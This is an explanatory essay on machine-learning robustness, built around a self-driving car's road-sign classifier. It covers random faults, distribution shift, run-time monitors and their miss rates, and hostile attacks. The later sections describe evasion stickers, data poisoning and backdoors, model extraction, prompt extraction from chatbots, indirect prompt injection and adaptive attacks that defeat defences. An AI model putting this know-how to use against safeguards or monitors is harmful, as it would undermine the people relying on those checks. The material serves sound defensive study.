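Every photograph contains sensor noise. Each pixel counts the photons of light that arrive while the shutter is open, and they arrive irregularly. If N photons arrive on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next with a standard deviation of √N. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons in daylight, its count varies by about 1%. At dusk it may collect only 100, and the variation rises to 10%. The camera's electronics add some more noise.

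Two photographs of the same stop sign, taken a moment apart, are never quite identical. A classifier usually gives the same answer to both, but a carmaker needs to know how often it doesn't.

### Probabilistic robustness

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, gives this quantity an exact definition. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the prediction stays the same when the disturbance comes from a stated distribution:

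PR(x, γ) = P( f(x′) = f(x) ), with x′ drawn from Pr(· | x) and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ

Here x is the original photograph, x′ is a disturbed copy, Pr(· | x) is the distribution of disturbed copies, and γ is the largest disturbance allowed. A value of 0.999 means that one disturbed copy in a thousand changes the answer. A system is worst-case robust only if no permitted copy changes the answer, however unlikely that copy is. Zhao argues that the probability is more useful in benign settings, where a small enough risk is acceptable and nobody is searching for a copy that changes the answer.

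The definition compares the model's outputs with each other, not with the correct answer. If a classifier mistakes the stop sign in a photograph for a speed-limit sign, and makes the same mistake under every disturbance, its probabilistic robustness for that photograph is 1. The carmaker therefore also has to check that f(x) is correct. The formula describes a single photograph, so measuring the robustness of the whole system requires averaging over the photographs that cars actually take.

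The simplest estimate comes from sampling. The engineers draw n disturbed copies, run the classifier on each and count the changed answers. If none changes, that doesn't prove a failure rate of zero. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the engineers need enough trials for this chance to be no more than 5% at p = 0.001:

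0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 failure-free trials are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a system's failure rate is below one in a thousand. In general, the number of failure-free trials needed is about 3/p, where p is the claimed failure rate, so a claim of one in a million takes about three million trials. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement for one in a thousand rises to about 4,700 trials.

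This calculation does not depend on how the model works or how many parameters it has, but it requires independent draws from the stated distribution. Testing on 3,000 noisy copies of one photograph supports a claim about that photograph only. Similarly, 3,000 frames from one drive are not independent, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene.

Several methods in Zhao's survey use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can lie from the true average. Its basic form would require about 1.5 million clean trials for the same claim, because it doesn't account for failures being rare. Other methods use multi-level splitting for very small failure rates. Engineers keep the disturbances that bring the model closest to changing its answer, generate new ones near them, and repeat. If about one in ten disturbances passes each stage, six stages reach an event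 with a one-in-a-million chance without millions of random trials.

### Why redundancy, error correction and averaging work

The standard defences rely on independent errors seldom coinciding. Suppose three chips run the classifier and the car acts on the majority answer. If each chip independently errs on one photograph in 1,000 (p = 0.001), the majority is wrong only when at least two chips err, so the chance of a wrong majority is at most 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million.

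Error-correcting codes apply the same reasoning to memory. The chip stores a few check bits with each word of data. Each check bit records whether a certain group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and the combination of checks that fail identifies the flipped bit, which the chip then flips back. A typical code corrects one flip in a word and detects two. Two flips that get past this protection may do little more damage than one. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that a language model called Phi had an average accuracy over 13 benchmarks of 63.97 with one flip and 61.92 with two flips in the same weight.

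Averaging frames reduces the camera's noise. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, it falls with the square root of the number of frames averaged, so the average of nine frames has a third of the noise of a single frame.

Dave, Marchisio and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems* that double and triple redundancy are highly effective, especially against soft errors, but have too much overhead for neural networks on devices with limited resources. Repeating only part of the work reduces this overhead. Altenbernd and Wiesner found that recomputing the latest training step after a suspicious update could effectively limit the damage. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes a chip that repeats randomly chosen operations on a neighbouring circuit during otherwise idle moments.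 This method found defective chips that every other test had missed.

Memory codes don't help when the calculation is wrong, because the chip stores the wrong result with check bits that match it. Zheng and colleagues found no relation between the number of memory errors and silent corruption in ByteDance's defective GPUs.

### Shared causes and changing rates

Three chips on one power supply can all miscalculate when the voltage drops. If a tenth of each chip's errors come from a cause that affects all three in the same way, those errors alone make the majority wrong on one photograph in 10,000, more than 30 times as often as with independent errors. Adding a fourth or fifth chip on the same supply would hardly reduce these errors. Averaging doesn't remove shared errors either, because a pixel that is stuck on white stays white in all nine frames. ByteDance's diagnostic system, which compares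 copies of the same training calculation, can't identify faulty hardware by majority if every copy is corrupted in the same way. Zheng and colleagues think this is unlikely, since defective GPUs in their clusters have been rare and independent.

Error rates also change with conditions. Cosmic-ray particles are more common at high altitude, where there is less air above to absorb them. According to Meta, silent corruption depends on a device's voltage, frequency, temperature and age. At ByteDance, tests before deployment caught only 25% of the confirmed cases, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment. Three thousand clean trials on a new chip in a cool laboratory therefore don't justify any claim about a five-year-old chip in a hot car. The errors can still be random under any one set of conditions, but the carmaker has to test across the conditions in which its cars will be used and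 know roughly how common each is.

A defective chip fits the definition of a random threat even less well, because its errors can depend on the numbers it processes. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication with inputs of different sizes, one GPU made mistakes only within certain ranges. Which car receives such a chip may be random, but the model's weights and the photographs it processes then help determine when the chip fails, so retraining the model could change the failure rate without any change to the hardware. Because of this dependence, generic stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, and ByteDance now tests suspect chips by replaying the exact model and data that were running when the problem began.

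## Environmental threats: when the surroundings change

Fog that obscures road signs is not a deliberate attack on a classifier, and neither are cosmic rays that strike its memory. But fog has a pattern that particle strikes lack. It fades distant signs more than near ones, and it can last for days and affect every car in a region. Taking a majority vote across several chips or averaging several camera frames therefore does little against fog, because all the chips process foggy images and all the frames contain the same fog.

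The distribution of an environmental threat is also usually unknown beforehand. Engineers can sample a camera's noise in a laboratory, but they can't sample next winter's weather or the signs a road authority will introduce in five years.

### Error in training and in use

Let P be the distribution of labelled photographs behind the training data, and Q the distribution that the cars meet on the road. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. The classifier f has an expected error under each:

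R_P(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from P

R_Q(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from Q

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) calls the increase from R_P to R_Q distributional error. The usual test uses photographs held back from training, so it estimates only R_P.

Suppose the classifier misreads one sign in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 50 in fog. If 0.2% of the training photographs show fog, R_P = 0.998 × 0.0001 + 0.002 × 0.02, or about 0.00014. In a month when 20% of photographs show fog, R_Q = 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.0041. The overall error rate is about 29 times as high, although the error rate in each kind of weather has not changed.

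The error rate can increase by at most d, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. A wrong answer is one such event, so R_Q ≤ R_P + d. In the example, d is about 0.2, so the bound allows an error rate of about 20% when the true rate is 0.4%. The engineers also can't calculate d, because they don't know Q.

### How the two distributions come apart

The probability of a photograph x with label y can be written in two ways:

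p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Each kind of shift changes one of these factors.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes, but a given photograph still has the same correct label. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, give the example of a classifier trained on signs in a place where it rarely snows and then used on signs in heavy snow. The redesigned stop sign also belongs here, because it looks different but means the same.

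Regional differences in sign design have a similar effect. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) note that models often do much worse in a new region, even on signs of nominally the same kind. They assembled TS-1M, a dataset of more than a million images in 454 categories from many countries. To test how well models transfer to a new dataset, they left that dataset out of training and, if it came from a single region, left out all other images from that region too. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text, did well in this test and on rare signs.

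In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change, but each kind of sign looks the same as before. If warnings of a bend are ten times as common as warnings of falling rocks in the training data, "bend" is the better answer for a distant sign too blurred to tell which of the two it is. At those frequencies, it is right 10 times out of 11. On a mountain road where both signs are equally common, the same answer is right only half the time. If the classifier's scores are sound probabilities, engineers can correct them by estimating the new class frequencies, multiplying the score for each class by its new frequency divided by its old one, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

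The relation between input and label, p(y | x), can also change. Suppose the classifier has to return the speed limit in kilometres per hour. If a country that posts its limits in miles switches to kilometres and keeps the design of its signs, the correct answer for a sign that reads "50" falls from 80 to 50. The photographs look the same, so no check on the photographs alone can detect the change. Ben Braiek and Khomh use the term "concept drift" for cases where what a model has learned becomes obsolete.

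Mohseni and colleagues have a different third category, which covers inputs that share no content with the training data, such as a new kind of sign. The classifier has no label for such a sign, so every answer it can give is wrong.

### Corruption benchmarks

Researchers can't test a model on the real Q in advance, so they use artificial distortions instead. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which was the standard test for years. They took test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and added noise, blur, weather effects and digital flaws such as compression, each at five strengths. The models being tested had trained only on clean photographs, so the distortions were new to them.

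The score compares a model's error rates E with those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For a corruption c, added up over the strengths s, it is:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(model, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

The mean corruption error averages a model's error on each corruption, measured relative to AlexNet's. At 50%, a model makes about half as many errors as AlexNet. A model can score low just by being more accurate in general, so a relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean photographs. Both versions weight every corruption equally. Cars don't encounter fog, snow and image compression equally often, so a carmaker would have to weight the results by the conditions it expects.

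ImageNet-C has since lost much of its value as a test of how models handle unexpected distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that newer models train on images from the web, where blur and compression are common, so a high score may mean only that a model has trained on similar distortions. They made six highly artificial distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Accuracy fell much further than on ImageNet-C, although the best models matched or beat the best human observers. When they trained one model on the new distortions, its accuracy on photographs broken into bent vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, which shows that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify most of them. Prior exposure makes a benchmark less useful, but a carmaker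 should still welcome it, because a classifier trained on many foggy images is better prepared for fog on the road.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can fail on distortions that people barely notice. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters under 133 settings. On questions that depend heavily on the picture, a mild blur like that of frosted glass lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points, while a severe change in brightness lowered it by 1.6. Turning the picture upside down reduced it by 10.3 points. The largest drop, up to 34 points, came from resampling, the kind of operation software uses to rescale a picture. For the carmaker, a change in the car's own preprocessing could therefore do more damage than bad light. Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause is how these models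 cut pictures into patches, but they did not test this. They also left out the large commercial models, which may behave differently.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss some of the damage. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making predictions less reliable. Some wrong answers became right, but the change was unstable.

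Test software also needs maintenance as models and conditions change. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, found 28 open-source tools for testing robustness, only five of which had received any changes in the 180 days before January 21, 2026. The others may still work, but their users can't count on updates.

### Changes in what users ask

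A language model's surroundings are mainly its users. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how users' prompts change, using a million real prompts from April 2023 to May 2024. They trained small language models on prompts from one period, place or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o, a larger model, judged whether each model's answers were better than those of a model trained on data from the test setting.

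The models with mismatched training data lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between groups of users. Two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, so losing 73% is a clear disadvantage, but the figure doesn't measure how bad the answers were. The effect of time was smaller in one example, where a model trained on the earliest months lost 53% of comparisons and tied 15% on prompts from several months later. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to much larger models with broader training.

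### Operating limits and run-time monitors

If engineers can't make a model reliable everywhere, they can restrict where it operates. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a self-driving car, it might include paved roads in daylight and exclude heavy snow. A run-time monitor checks the system while it operates and rejects inputs or outputs that seem unsafe. The car might then slow down or hand control to the driver.

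Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, connect monitors with the fault categories from dependability engineering (interaction, development and physical faults). The link is what they call a data threat, an input that could make the model fail. They distinguish three kinds:

| Data threat | Position of the input | Likely faults behind it | Monitor |
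|---|---|---|---|
| ODD violation | Outside the stated operating conditions | Interaction faults | ODD monitor, which checks rules about conditions such as position or weather |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) threat | Inside the ODD but unlike the training data | Development faults, such as gaps in the training data | OOD monitor, which compares inputs with the training data |
| In-distribution error | Similar to the training data, but the model gets it wrong | Development or physical faults, or subtle interaction faults such as attacks | Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, which looks for signs of error in the model's internal values or answers |

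Dario and colleagues acknowledge that faults and monitors match only partially. A flipped bit in the model's memory leaves the photograph unchanged, so inspecting the input cannot reveal the fault. Conversely, a model may handle an unusual input correctly, in which case the data threat causes no failure.

The classification also depends on the engineers' decisions. Fog is an ODD violation if the carmaker excludes it from the operating conditions. If the carmaker includes fog but the training data has no foggy photographs, it is an OOD threat. If the training data has plenty of foggy photographs and the classifier still misreads a sign in fog, the misreading is an in-distribution error.

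Dario and colleagues tried the scheme on a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Their ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft within certain limits of position and angle. The available data did not include the weather, so the ODD monitor checked only the position and angle. The OOD monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges, and rejected pictures whose values were extreme compared with the training data. The OMS monitor recorded the range of values in the model's last layer during correct detections and rejected answers when the values fell outside that range.

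The model was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It was wrong on 20.2% of the test images by a strict standard for locating the runway. The table's first three columns of figures are shares of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
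|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, since the combination catches almost half of the errors and each type adds to the total. They also consider the loss of correct answers too high for safety-critical use. The last column is less favourable to the monitors. Together the three monitors reject about 41% of the images, but the model's error rate falls only from 20.2% on all images to 17.7% on those that remain. The errors they catch make up 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 8.2%. The OMS monitor does best compared with random rejection, catching nearly twice as many errors.

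In a second experiment they corrupted the test images with noise, fog, changes in brightness and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor played no part, because the corruptions did not alter the aircraft's recorded position. With the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the OOD monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. In the heaviest fog, the OOD monitor missed errors on only 1.2% of images but discarded correct answers on 66.6%. It was much weaker against medium-strength frosted-glass blur, catching errors on 6.0% of images and missing them on 32.7%. The OMS monitor missed most errors under every corruption, perhaps because a distortion that causes the model to make errors also affects the internal values the monitor uses.

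Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for corrupted images because they are rare. That may be true of images from a faulty camera, but environmental threats can last. If a monitor rejects nearly every picture taken in fog, a week of fog would leave the car without sign recognition for that week, and the carmaker would need to provide a safe way for it to drive without it.

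### When the system changes its surroundings

A system's own outputs can also change Q. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear and sends thousands of drivers there, the road fills up and the prediction turns out wrong. Researchers call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative. The distribution then depends on the model f, so we should write it as Q(f). If engineers retrain on data from Q(f₀), they get a new model f₁, and using it creates another distribution, Q(f₁). Repeated retraining may eventually produce a stable model, or each new model may keep changing the distribution it was trained on.

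The road-sign classifier could enter such a feedback loop if the carmaker used its answers as labels for new training photographs. If it read the redesigned stop sign as "no entry", the wrong label would enter the training data and the next version would learn the mistake. Maps could also spread errors. In a road trial, Zhao and colleagues combined recognised signs with their locations and traffic rules to annotate a map. If other cars relied on a map like this, one car's misreading would become part of their surroundings. Nobody intends these errors, but the threat comes from the system itself.

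People also adapt to a system without meaning any harm. Drivers who learn that these cars brake early for stop signs may start to overtake them before junctions, so the cameras see more signs half hidden by passing vehicles. A resident who notices that the cars obey every speed-limit sign might put up a home-made one to keep the street quiet. Unlike fog, the home-made sign is a deliberate attempt to influence the system, but the resident doesn't want the system to fail. An attacker does, and may also work through the surroundings. For example, in *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned realistic rain to mislead vision-language models.

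Language models have the same difficulty. Users learn which requests get good answers and change what they ask, and engineers cannot tell from the prompts alone how much of a shift in requests comes from this. A launch can therefore make earlier error rates out of date, and engineers need to measure them again once people are used to the system.

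## Hostile threats: when someone searches for the weak point

Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put tape on it, watch whether the cars still stop, and move the tape if they do. A threat is hostile when an agent with a goal chooses its action after learning something about the system. The disturbance then depends on the model and its defences. If engineers retrain the road-sign classifier to ignore tape, the attacker may switch to paint, whereas fog does not adapt to the retraining.

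A majority vote among chips that run the same model doesn't help against a doctored sign, just as it doesn't help against fog. A vote among three different models is safer, but an attack designed for one model often works on others, so their errors are not independent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that separately trained models have partly overlapping boundaries between classes, which would explain why the same attack works on several models.

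### The worst case and the average

If engineers expect only chance disturbances, they can look for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

min over θ of E[ loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P and δ drawn at random

If they expect an attacker, they replace the average over disturbances with a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P

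As before, x is a photograph with correct label y, P is the distribution they come from, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The attacker changes the pixel values by δ, whose size ‖δ‖ may be at most ε. For each photograph, the attacker finds the permitted change that causes the greatest loss. E is the average of these losses over all photographs, and the engineers choose θ to make that average small. Because the maximum is inside the expression, the attacker chooses δ after the engineers have fixed θ.

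Adversarial training solves this problem approximately. At each step, the training software searches for a harmful change to a photograph, then trains the model on the altered photograph with its correct label. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences that have held up, but it takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on unaltered inputs.

A simple classifier shows how far the average and the worst case can differ. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by either w or −w, adds up the results and answers "stop" if the total is above zero. Someone then raises or lowers every pixel value by ε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about √10,000 × wε, or 100wε. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the same way and move the total by 10,000wε. If the total starts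 at 2,000wε, the attacker can change the answer by getting slightly more than 6,000 of the 10,000 directions right. Random changes have a chance of less than one in 10⁸⁶ of doing the same, so tests with random noise would be extremely unlikely to reveal this weakness.

Similarly, a test set can miss inputs that only an attacker would produce. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, point out that a standard guarantee in learning theory covers only the expected loss over the data distribution P. A model can be 100% accurate by this measure and still be wrong about inputs that have zero probability under P. Mistakes on a particular pattern of tape therefore don't affect the measured error until an attacker uses that pattern.

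Using the maximum also means assuming that the attacker wants whatever harms the owner most. Some attackers want a particular wrong answer instead. For example, someone who wants cars to stop unnecessarily would look for the change that makes "stop" the most likely answer, even if a change that makes cars speed up would cause a greater loss.

### Barreno's three axes

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, divide attacks along three axes:

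- Influence: a causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack exploits errors that the finished model already makes.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, while an availability attack makes the system unusable, usually by causing it to reject legitimate inputs.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad range of them.

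The three axes have two options each, which gives eight classes. The four examples below come from spam filtering, and each can be targeted or indiscriminate.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Harmless messages that resemble a planned advertisement teach the filter to let it through | Spam that contains ordinary words teaches the filter to block normal mail |
| Exploratory | A spammer disguises the wording of an advertisement | An attacker causes a flood of unwanted replies to someone's inbox |

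Barreno and colleagues treat the contest as a game in which the defender chooses a training procedure and the attacker chooses or alters data. The influence axis determines the order of moves, since a causative attacker acts before training finishes. The other two axes determine which errors harm the defender. In a targeted integrity attack, for example, nearly all of the defender's loss comes from letting one particular message through.

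The scheme fits a spam filter better than a road-sign classifier. Barreno and colleagues consider only systems that sort inputs into harmful and benign, so an integrity violation is a harmful input that passes as benign. This definition doesn't fit a misread stop sign, because a stop sign belongs to neither category. Papernot and colleagues define an attack on integrity more broadly, as one that produces outputs the attacker has chosen, so their definition covers a stop sign that the classifier reads as a speed limit. They add attacks on confidentiality, which expose the model or its training data.

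### The NIST taxonomy

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2 (Vassilev et al.), separates predictive systems, such as the road-sign classifier, from generative systems, which produce text or images. It classifies attacks on each kind of system by four features.

The first feature is the stage of the life cycle, either training or deployment. The second is the attacker's goal, which can be to disrupt the service (availability), make it give wrong answers that suit the attacker (integrity) or extract restricted information (privacy). Attackers of generative systems may also want to get around the owner's restrictions on use, which the taxonomy calls misuse.

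The third feature is capability. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use. Others may only be able to send queries and see the answers. With generative systems, an attacker may also control documents or web pages that the model reads while it works.

The fourth feature is how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the system's defences, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, because they need only the access that any customer has. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how a system performs against the worst possible adversary.

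NIST published the first version of the taxonomy in January 2024. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the 2025 edition renamed the "abuse" class "misuse" to cover a wider range of attacks. NIST replaced the file by Vassilev and colleagues with a corrected one in April 2025. In June it noted an error on a page of the attack index, which it planned to fix in a later revision.

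AI 100-2 covers only part of the hostile class, leaving conventional attacks on the computers around a model to other taxonomies. It covers reconstructing the carmaker's model by sending it queries, but not breaking into a server and copying the model file. The carmaker therefore also needs an ordinary security checklist.

### Evasion, poisoning, extraction and direct prompting

The table applies the taxonomy to four main types of attack.

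| Attack | Stage | Goal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | Control of an input; queries also help |
| Poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Control of some training data or of the model |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
| Direct prompting | Deployment | Any of the four | Queries |

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers misled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on real signs. The stickers had to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker faces the same changing conditions as the carmaker. Attackers can allow for these conditions by searching for a change that works under many simulated ones.

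Black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while engineers need about 3,000 random trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a thousand. The attacker can find a failure in fewer trials by using each answer to choose the next query.

Poisoning changes what a model learns. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mistrain its spam filter, so that later malicious messages would get through. They could try this because Google continually updated the filter with new mail. A carmaker that retrains its classifier on pictures from customers' cars gives attackers a similar opportunity. In one form of poisoning, a backdoor, the model misbehaves only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, so a test on ordinary photographs can miss it.

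In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct it. Researchers have done this with several online services. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that queries cannot produce an exact copy and that producing even a functionally equivalent one takes a prohibitive amount of computation in the general case. An attacker may need neither, because attacks often transfer between models. A rough copy of the road-sign classifier could be good enough for designing stickers at home.

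A direct prompting attack comes from the main user of a generative model. For example, a customer might try to make a company's chatbot reveal its operator's confidential instructions. Hiding instructions in material that the model retrieves is a separate type of attack, called indirect prompt injection.

Apostol Vassilev has since published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST describes it as an extension of Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems. The proof gives no method for finding a prompt that succeeds, and defenders can still make the search difficult enough that most attackers give up. This kind of deterrence does not apply to random faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays.

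### Testing against attackers who adapt

Withstanding a known attack shows only that a defence has stopped one way of searching for a harmful change. Another search may succeed, so a model's accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. It is therefore sensible, though difficult in practice, to consider how a mitigation performs against unforeseen attacks, as SC Media reports that NIST's 2025 edition does.

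A defence can make an attacker's search fail even though harmful changes to the input still exist. Many white-box attacks calculate how the loss responds to each pixel value, then adjust the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Some defences add a processing step that makes this calculation uninformative, which researchers call gradient masking. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with the defence in mind, can replace that step with a simpler approximation when calculating how to adjust the pixels.

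*Keep It Real* (2025) measured the effect on defences that try to remove an attacker's changes by compressing and rebuilding each picture before classification. The table gives the percentage of pictures still classified correctly with two of the compression models, Hyperprior and HiFiC.

| Attack | Hyperprior | HiFiC |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 48.76 | 59.52 |
| Standard white-box | 78.84 | 11.83 |
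| Adaptive, ignoring the compression when calculating gradients | 10.94 | 44.65 |
| Adaptive, using a substitute network to calculate gradients | 0.98 | 24.04 |

Hyperprior appears far more robust than HiFiC under the standard white-box attack, but the substitute network reduces its accuracy to almost zero. HiFiC does worst under the standard attack. Because no single attack is hardest for both defences, the fairest summary of each is its lowest accuracy, which is 0.98% for Hyperprior and 11.83% for HiFiC. The evaluation also included a version of CRDR that reconstructs images realistically. It remained robust under all the attacks tried on it, though a better attack may still break it.

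A test can also give the wrong result because the simulated attacker has the wrong goal. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that add "dummy" classes to a classifier as a safe destination for attacked inputs. Standard attack software stops once any wrong class scores higher than the right one. A dummy class is usually the easiest to reach, so the software records a success even though the defender has suffered no harm. The test then exaggerates the defence's strength because the software never looks for a change that would do damage.

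Researchers have known for years that defences that withstand fixed attacks can fail against attacks adapted to them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how adaptive attacks defeated ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, then seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and then 13 more defences from 2018 to 2020. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks also fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same mistake in tests of whether attackers can reconstruct training data, where some defences appeared to protect privacy because researchers tested them with fixed attacks.

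Some defences do better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against printed patches, which resemble stickers on signs. An adaptive attack easily bypassed one defence, SAC, but another, PAD, remained robust. The paper attributes PAD's success partly to a complex component that makes gradients hard to use. That is a weak reason for confidence, because Hyperprior's protection also depended on this difficulty.

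Certified defences avoid this uncertainty by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, the software adds random noise to many copies of a photograph and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading answer has probability p, the guarantee covers every change with an L₂ size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 give R ≈ 0.58. Changing every value in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by 8/255, which people barely notice, has an L₂ size of about 12. The guarantee therefore excludes many changes that are too small to see, and a sticker is usually well outside it too. Fog may be as well. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a robustness guarantee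 may depend on a threat model that natural changes in the data do not satisfy.

### Attackers with ordinary means

The min-max formula assumes an attacker who always finds the most harmful permitted change. Real attackers have very different skills and budgets. They range from curious individuals to states, which NIST's 2012 risk guide includes among its adversarial sources. Some of the more sophisticated attacks have come from researchers. Vassilev and colleagues describe one group that trained its own model to learn how to evade a commercial email protection system. This demonstration did not lead to attacks by others.

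Fraudsters have often used simpler methods that don't require calculating gradients. In the second half of 2020, the identity verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. US prosecutors later said a man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

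Vassilev and colleagues also cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation to alter them. However, because the sample contained only uncertain pages, it would have excluded any more sophisticated attack that made the detector classify a page as safe.

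Intent and adaptation can also occur separately. A vandal who covers a stop sign with stickers for fun means harm but may not know that cars use a classifier. The choice of stickers doesn't depend on the model, so the carmaker can measure an average error rate on photographs of vandalised signs. Someone who returns every day with a different sticker until a car fails to stop is closer to the attacker in the min-max formula, even if they know nothing about machine learning. Both are hostile in the ordinary sense, but a test on photographs of past vandalism is useful only against the first.

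Barreno and colleagues would rather overestimate an attacker's abilities than underestimate them, as is common in security research. But if the carmaker uses adversarial training to prepare for an expert attacker who never comes, its classifier will probably misread ordinary signs more often. The training also wouldn't protect against a vandal who cuts the sign down.

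## Why one weakness is open to all three kinds of threat

A car's image classifier has a decision boundary, the set of pictures at which its answer changes. If a photograph of a stop sign lies close to that boundary, sensor noise (a random threat), fog (an environmental threat) or a well-placed sticker (a hostile threat) can push it across, and the car misreads the sign. All three threats act on the same weakness, the photograph's closeness to the boundary. Memory chips, training labels and random number generators also have weaknesses that all three kinds of threat can act on.

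### How far a push moves the score

The geometry is simplest for a linear classifier. It multiplies each of the d pixel values xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds a constant b and answers "stop" if the total is above zero:

s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

A change δ to the picture moves this score by w·δ, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. If δ has length e (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and θ is the angle between δ and w, then

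w·δ = e ‖w‖ cos θ

An attacker who knows the weights w pushes the input in the direction opposite to w. Then cos θ = −1 and the score falls by e‖w‖, the largest drop a push of length e can cause.

A random push is equally likely to point in any direction. The squared cosines of its angles with the d coordinate axes always add up to 1, so by symmetry each of them averages 1/d. The same average applies to the direction of w, because a random push has no preference for the axes. The typical change in the score is therefore

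e ‖w‖ / √d

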